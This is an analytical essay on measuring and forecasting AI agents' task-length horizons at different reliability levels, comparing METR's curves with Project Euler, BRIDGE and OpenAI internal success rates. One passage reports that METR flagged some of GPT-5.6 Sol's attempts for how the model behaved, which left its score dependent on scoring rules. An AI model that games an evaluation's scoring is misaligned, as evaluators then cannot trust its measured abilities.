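With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 99% horizon would be 23 minutes on the exponential curve, 16 minutes on the log-logistic with β = 1 and 84 seconds on the Weibull with κ = 0.6. If the 99% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 27 hours in September 2028 on the exponential, November 2028 on the log-logistic and December 2029 on the Weibull. A doubling time of 4.2 months would delay the first two dates by four months and the third by six. All these dates assume that typical slopes from the older tasks also hold for the new ones.

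### Why the growth rate is more robust

Uncertainty in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but in ErnestScribbler's check of 29 November 2026 it changed doubling times by less than 10%.

A systematic error in the human times has little effect on the growth rate. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every agent's horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the trend line moves up but keeps the same slope. At the current pace, this brings a forecast date forward by a little over four months. Counting failed human attempts brings it forward by one to two months. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by more than either of these if the target is more than about 12 doublings away.

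An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the line. METR may have introduced such an error by using more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data needed to check it. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, but tasks recorded as 10 hours would take a typical tester 20. Progress measured as going from one minute to 10 hours, about nine doublings, would then be about ten doublings, and the true doubling time would be 10% shorter than the measured one.

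METR's correction in March 2026 tilted the trend slightly. METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty on slopes lowered recent agents' 50% horizons and changed those of earlier agents less. The penalty had therefore made growth look slightly faster than it was. METR also warned that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as agents approached the limits of the task suite.

### Horizons beyond the longest task

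Before the November update, METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the 50% horizons of the strongest agents partly depended on extrapolation too. Opus 4.6's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. Its upper end was more than twice as long as any task in the suite.

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, expected the best 50% horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra then guessed that horizons on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure them. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her first guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't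 show which guess was better.

When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon has to be estimated by extending the fitted curve to longer tasks. For example, an agent that completes 80% of 30-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 93 hours on the exponential curve, 120 hours on the log-logistic with β = 1 and 198 hours on the Weibull with κ = 0.6, although all three curves pass through the same measured point.

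Random error also makes long horizons hard to estimate. With a β of 0.86, an agent with a 60-hour horizon completes 76% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 120-hour horizon completes 85%. METR's suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Even if these tasks were independent, the standard error of a success rate near 80% would be about seven percentage points, so it would be hard to tell these two agents apart by their scores.

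A larger uncertainty is how difficult longer tasks will be for AI. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, and none of their statistical models uses release dates. But they see no reason why the roughly straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI should continue beyond 30 hours. It could flatten, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. If it flattened over another fifteenfold range of lengths, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon by nearly four doublings, which would look like 14 months of progress. If it became steep instead, progress would appear to stall.

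They also suggest a chart that needs less extrapolation. It shows each agent's chance of success at fixed task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours, rather than the task length at which each agent reaches 50%. If the lines for two lengths run close together, the difference between those lengths is a poor measure of what an agent can do. A forecaster interested in reliability could follow a single line to see how quickly failures on, say, one-hour tasks become rarer. The success rates still come from a fitted curve, but these lengths all lie within the range that METR tested.

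Long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones, because, as Cotra argues, human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Debugging one failing test is hard to share, but a month-long software project usually has parts that several people can build at once. In the extreme case, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

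Even if splitting a year-long project into shorter tasks did work, the project's success would depend on the reliability tail. A year of full-time work is about 25 tasks of 80 hours. If agents completed each task 80% of the time, independently, and nobody checked the results, the whole project would succeed 0.4% of the time. At 99% per task, it would succeed 78% of the time. With good checks between tasks, lower reliability might be enough.

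### Where the AI and human curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which an agent is still more reliable than people, which is the length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one. METR's human curve is at 22% for 16-hour tasks and would fall to about 3% for one-month tasks, so a fixed 50% standard may require a higher success rate from AI than people achieve on long tasks. GPT-5's curve crosses the human curve at 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon.

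This crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If both trends are extended as exponentials, the crossing point reaches one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon does so in November 2030.

The fast growth partly reflects how the measure works. If both curves are log-logistic, they cross at:

ln *t* = (β_A ln *h*_A − β_H ln *h*_H) / (β_A − β_H)

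Here A stands for the agent and H for people. When the slopes are similar, the denominator is close to zero, so the crossing point can be very large.

Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a success rate of 22% at 16 hours, which gives a β_H of 0.53. The invented agent, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.86, has a success curve that crosses theirs at about 220 hours, where both succeed 6% of the time. If the agent's β drops to 0.6 and its 50% horizon stays the same, its 80% horizon falls from two hours to one, but the crossing point moves to 56 million hours, or more than 6,000 years. There, both would succeed about once in 11,000 attempts.

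Claude Opus 4.5's slope, for example, had almost reached the human slope, which gave the model a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. Neither curve had data beyond 30 hours, and the figure depends almost entirely on a small difference between two noisy slopes. METR's fits at the time also included the penalty that flattened slopes.

The post's forecasts of when AI will beat people at every task length also vary widely. A hyperbolic trend, which reaches infinity at a finite date, gives September 2026. The post also considers that METR's testers may have had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If people would really complete 80% of 16-hour tasks, the date moves to April 2027. Extending the very noisy trend in the agents' slopes gives about 2029.

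The post favours the hyperbolic trend because it fits the crossing points far better than an exponential does, with a statistical weight of 0.99 against 0.01. For METR's ordinary 50% horizons, the two trends fit about equally well, with weights of 0.45 and 0.55. The post cautions that these weights are sensitive to which agents the analysis includes.

If agents' curves are getting flatter, as the post's argument requires, their 99% horizons are growing more slowly than their 50% horizons. The flattening that makes agents look almost unlimited on this measure would then be bad news for users who need high reliability.

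### Growth curves that fit equally well

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four growth curves to the results of METR's enlarged suite. Each curve relates an agent's ability to its release date, and ability determines the logarithm of the agent's horizon. A straight line therefore means exponential growth, with a doubling time of 4.3 months in his model. With a quadratic, the doubling time shrinks. A power law can bend either way, but the fitted one also accelerates. The fourth curve levels off.

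All four shapes fit about equally well, and their scores for predicting omitted data were too close to choose between them, but their forecasts are very different. The shape that levels off almost never reaches one month. The table gives the average forecast dates for the other three, using both definitions of an 80% horizon: success on a task of typical difficulty and average success over all tasks of that length.

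| Target | Straight line | Power law | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | Sep 2028 | Jan 2028 | Nov 2027 |
| One month, 80%, typical | Feb 2029 | Apr 2028 | Feb 2028 |
| One month, 80%, average | Oct 2030 | Jun 2029 | Jan 2029 |
| 125 years, 50% | Jul 2032 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2029 |
| 125 years, 80%, typical | Dec 2032 | Sep 2030 | Feb 2030 |
| 125 years, 80%, average | Aug 2034 | Sep 2031 | Dec 2030 |

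For one-month tasks at 80%, the definition matters about as much as the shape of growth. Changing the definition moves the forecast date by 11 to 20 months, and changing the shape moves it by 12 to 21 months. For 125-year tasks, the shape matters more, moving the date by 34 to 44 months compared with 10 to 20 months for the definition.

With the straight line, switching from typical to average success delays the forecast by 20 months at both targets, because a 26-fold difference in horizon is 4.7 doublings of 4.3 months each. Moss writes that the choice of definition changes forecasts by no more than about a year. This is roughly true of the two accelerating shapes, where each doubling takes less time than the last, but not of the straight line.

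The choice of units can affect a forecast as much as the statistical method. Judging from his dates, Moss seems to count a month as about 730 hours, the length of a calendar month. Using about 167 hours instead, the length of a month of full-time work, would make the straight-line dates for one-month tasks about nine months earlier.

The forecast from each shape also has a wide margin of error. For 125-year tasks at 50%, Moss's 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 for the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. He thinks these intervals are too narrow because his model treats the human times as exact.

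Older data might help rule out some shapes. Kwa replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older agents, the scores stayed close together. But the trend had a visible kink, with slower growth before it and faster growth after, and no single smooth curve captured it well.

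METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

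*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 revision, predicted a slowdown without fitting an S-curve. It put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) used a sizeable share of developers' computing power. The slowdown had not yet appeared in November 2026, when METR reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

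The assumed growth rate affects the forecast more than most choices of curve do. Starting from 27 hours, the 50% horizon would reach a calendar month in 17 months at the current rate and in 33 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

### The AI Futures Project and shrinking doublings

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also uses METR's horizons in its forecasts. The general approach is to choose a horizon at which AI could take over programming and estimate when the trend will reach it. Moss took his 125-year target from the project's milestone for an automated coder. A METR researcher has also published a simplified version of the project's model, which forecasts the near-full automation of AI research and development (METR, 2026).

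As *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* describes it, *AI 2027* projected the 80% horizon and assumed that growth would speed up until the horizon became infinite at a finite date. A simple way to represent this is to let each doubling take a fixed fraction *g* of the time the last one took. If the first takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take:

*d* × (1 − *g*^*n*) / (1 − *g*)

With *g* = 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With *g* = 1, growth is an ordinary exponential and the total time for *n* doublings is *d* × *n*.

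Suppose the best agent has a 50% horizon of 25 hours, close to METR's latest result, and the same slope as the invented agent. Its 80% horizon would then be 5 hours and its 99% horizon about 7 minutes. The next table shows how many months each horizon would take to reach 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work, if the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Success level required | *g* = 1 | *g* = 0.95 | *g* = 0.9 |
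|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 36 | 27 |
| 80% | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| 99% | 76 | 47 | 32 |

Requiring 99% rather than 50% success adds 28 months if growth is exponential, but only five if growth accelerates with *g* = 0.9. The choice of success level therefore matters much less to a forecaster who is confident that growth will accelerate than to one who expects steady growth.

The evidence about *g* is thin. According to a commenter replying to tdo, the accelerating line in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter considered GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against that line. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 42 minutes, about 2.5 doublings short of it. The line was therefore too high, but growth could still be accelerating from a lower level. METR's doubling time has since fallen from about seven months to 3.6, which is consistent with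 accelerating growth but also with a single speed-up around 2024 followed by steady growth. Moss tried a trend that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data barely changed the date he initially assumed.

AI may also speed up the research that improves it, which is a reason to expect acceleration that doesn't rely on past horizons. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A lasting speedup would keep shortening the horizon's doubling time only if the speedup continued to grow.

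With *g* = 0.9, the formula implies that infinitely many doublings take only 36 months. If slopes stay constant, the 50%, 80% and 99.9% horizons all become infinite on the same day. Oddly, an agent that still failed half of all very long tasks a month earlier would then complete tasks of any length without fail. A reliability ceiling of 99.5% would prevent this, because the agent would never have a 99.9% horizon, however much its 50% horizon grew.

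## Do other benchmarks and real work show the same drop at high reliability?

On METR's tasks, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Two other studies found a smaller drop, about twofold on mathematical puzzles and about threefold on a mix of benchmarks. Success rates from OpenAI's own research work suggest a larger drop, perhaps eightfold, though that estimate is based on only two numbers.

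### Mathematical puzzles

Holmes and Schmitt fitted both the exponential and METR's log-logistic curve to their 50 Project Euler problems. The website records how long after a problem's publication each user first submits the right answer, and they used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the problem's length. Slower times are less informative because some of those users probably started hours or days late.

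The table shows their three strongest AI models, with the ratios and 99% horizons that follow from the published figures.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 h 17 min | 1 h 21 min | 3.2 | 5.6 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 h 23 min | 1 h 16 min | 2.7 | 7.9 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 h 34 min | 1 h 18 min | 2.0 | 16 min |

Across all 17 AI models that worked without an elaborate solving program around them, the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 3.2, with a median of about 2. These ratios come from fitted curves. Only three or four problems are longer than the top models' 50% horizons, so those horizons are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 90% interval runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. The order of the three models reverses between 50% and 99%, but with intervals this wide, that could easily be noise.

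The human times matter even more. GPT-5.4's 50% horizon is 2.7 hours when the fastest person alone sets each problem's length and 107 hours when the 50 fastest people do, and the ratio rises from 3.2 to 6.2. For Opus 4.6, the same change makes the 50% horizon 14 times longer, but the ratio stays between 2.3 and 3.2. The choice of human comparison can therefore shift a whole curve far more than it changes the curve's steepness.

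### Task lengths inferred from AI results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long tasks take people from which AI models solve them. It combines METR's original 170 tasks with four benchmarks covering software repair, machine learning, cybersecurity and professional work. It uses the AI results to estimate each task's difficulty, then fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. The line gives an estimated human time for any task that AI models have tried, even if no person has tried it.

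Their formula for the probability of success *p* is:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* × (θ − *b*)

Here θ is the AI model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, as in Moss's model. At 50% success, *b* equals θ. At 80%, the task has to be easier by ln(4)/*a*, or 1.39 units if *a* is 1, which makes it 3.1 times shorter. It would be 1.8 times shorter if *a* were 2, and 9.6 times shorter if *a* were 0.5. The ratio therefore comes from the fitted value of *a*, and nobody has observed success reaching 80% at the predicted length.

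Two choices probably make this drop look smaller than METR's. Liu and colleagues treat a METR task as solved if at least half of an AI model's runs succeed, so five passes out of eight count the same as eight out of eight. They also predict human time from difficulty, whereas a user who picks tasks by length needs to predict difficulty from human time. Because the two don't match perfectly (R² is 0.81), fitting the line the other way would raise the ratio from 3.1 to 4.0, the lower end of METR's range. BRIDGE is not an independent check, since its time scale comes from METR's data.

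Small differences in the ratio become large ones at 99%, if the log-logistic curve holds that far.

| Data | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 paper | 4 to 6 | 99 to 380 |
| BRIDGE, with *a* = 1 | 3.1 | 42 |
| Project Euler | 1.6 to 3.2 | 5 to 46 |

The curves on Project Euler may be steep because its problems are more alike. The answer to each is a single number that a person finds with some mathematics and a program, so problems of the same length probably differ less in hidden difficulty. If so, METR's ratio would be a poor guide to the 99% horizon for a narrow kind of work.

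### When length does not predict success

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of freelance software jobs with the prices that clients paid. Kwa has noted that price did not predict whether AI models succeeded, even though a higher price should roughly mean more work. If an agent completes 40% of jobs at every price, its success curve is flat. It has no 80% horizon, because it does not reach 80% success at any price, and its median gives no information about its tail.

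Price may just be a bad measure of working time. But length can also predict less well when tasks cover a narrow range. METR's tasks run from a second to many hours, which helps explain BRIDGE's high R². If the scatter stayed the same but the tasks covered half the range on the logarithmic scale, the R² would fall from 0.81 to about 0.52. Length is therefore much less useful for choosing between a one-hour job and a three-hour job than you would expect from METR's chart.

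### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents. The September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the method. An AI classifier reviewed real sessions, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. The human times are therefore estimates, unlike most of METR's. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

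It updated the method for November's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table's success rates are for work without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Each month's horizons come from a log-logistic curve drawn through that month's two rates, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

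| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months but the 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, because the success rate rose proportionally more on the longer tasks. This flattened the curve, with β falling from 1.0 to 0.66. But the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks in either band, so small errors in the success rates change them a lot. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes.

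The flat curve also helps reconcile these success rates with OpenAI's September announcement of an "automated research intern". OpenAI said it could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. On the October curve, an agent would complete about 17% of three-day tasks unaided. That may be useful to a researcher who can recognise a good result, even though the same agents fail one in five 16-minute tasks.

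The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve AI models. If length alone explained this difference, the coding tasks would have to be about 39 times as long as the monitoring tasks. The kind of task is therefore probably a better predictor of success than length alone.

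### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He compares 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with what benchmarks would predict.

| Prediction of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's figure | Multiple of Google's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for matching AI models | 33 | 41 |
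| Benchmark estimate for the frontier on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The frontier estimate is 26.7 hours, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above. Naam takes Google's figure from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also points to limited automation. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved. The agreement between the two companies' figures is reassuring only if they judge success and estimate human time in similar ways.

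The benchmark time horizons are also estimates. Naam converted them from the AI models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, instead of using horizons METR had measured for these models. This adds another extrapolation, since METR could hardly confirm an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with its older suite.

METR's November update allows a more direct comparison because it gives a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Dividing that by the usual ratio of about five would give an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours, which is a fifth of Naam's frontier estimate but still 27 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The factor of 33 for matching models is therefore plausible, but the factor of 133 looks too high.

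Most of this gap is already present at the median. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data. At 80%, the gap is a factor of 20 to 27, depending on whether OpenAI's horizon is 16 or 12 minutes, so the steeper loss of reliability in real work adds roughly another factor of two. The calculation is rough because METR's figure is for the best public AI model, while OpenAI's researchers used a changing mixture of models.

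### Why real work might look worse

The next table shows how three possible causes would change the horizons of the invented agent from the earlier sections.

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 h | 2 h | 2.9 min |
| People do the same tasks ten times faster | 1 h | 12 min | 17 s |
| Tasks of the same length vary more in difficulty (β = 0.6) | 10 h | 1 h | 17 s |
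| 15% of tasks always fail | 6.6 h | 24 min | none |

If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, while METR's assume a newcomer, the 5- to 18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers would by itself reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7. A different human standard shifts the whole curve, so this would also explain why so much of the gap appears at 50%.

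Naam's own explanation is that real work is messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a program can score. This messiness probably varies between tasks. One request comes with clear instructions and a test, while another depends on something a colleague said last week. The variation adds hidden difficulty, which flattens the curve and hurts the reliability tail most. The wide gap between OpenAI's 79% and 25% fits this explanation. Messiness could shift the curve too, if it made every task harder by about the same amount.

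Stricter judging can move the median or create a ceiling. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts because of how the model behaved. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours with those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Scoring rules alone can therefore move a median by a factor of 24. A judge who wrongly rejects a fixed share of good work, however short the task, creates a ceiling, as in the table's last row.

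OpenAI's November figures count only success without intervention, which is a strict standard. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes cuts the success rate for those tasks by more than half. METR's agents also work alone, but they get complete instructions at the start. A researcher may intervene just to supply a detail that a METR task would have included in those instructions.

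Selection is harder to weigh because it could bias the results either way. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that some of the rise in success since March may come from researchers learning what to delegate. That would make agents look better than they would on randomly chosen work. But OpenAI also found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over the year, which could hide real progress at any given length. If researchers are choosier about long tasks than short ones, selection would also flatten the curve.

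Some of the work may also be impossible. Naam lists this among the objections to his comparison, along with doubts about ECI and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other companies. No agent could complete a research request if the idea is wrong or the data don't exist. If 19% of requests were like this, the invented agent's 80% horizon would fall from 2 hours to under 4 minutes, while its 50% horizon would still be 5.7 hours. At 20%, it would have no 80% horizon. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of 33 at the 80% level, but not the twelvefold gap at 50%.

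Using the wrong curve could also matter. Both companies' horizons fall within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If internal tasks follow the same pattern, a multiple of the 80% horizon would be a poor measure of the gap in ability.

Success rates on very short internal tasks would help separate these explanations. The invented agent should still complete 97% of one-minute tasks if people are ten times faster than METR's testers, but only 85% if 15% of tasks always fail.
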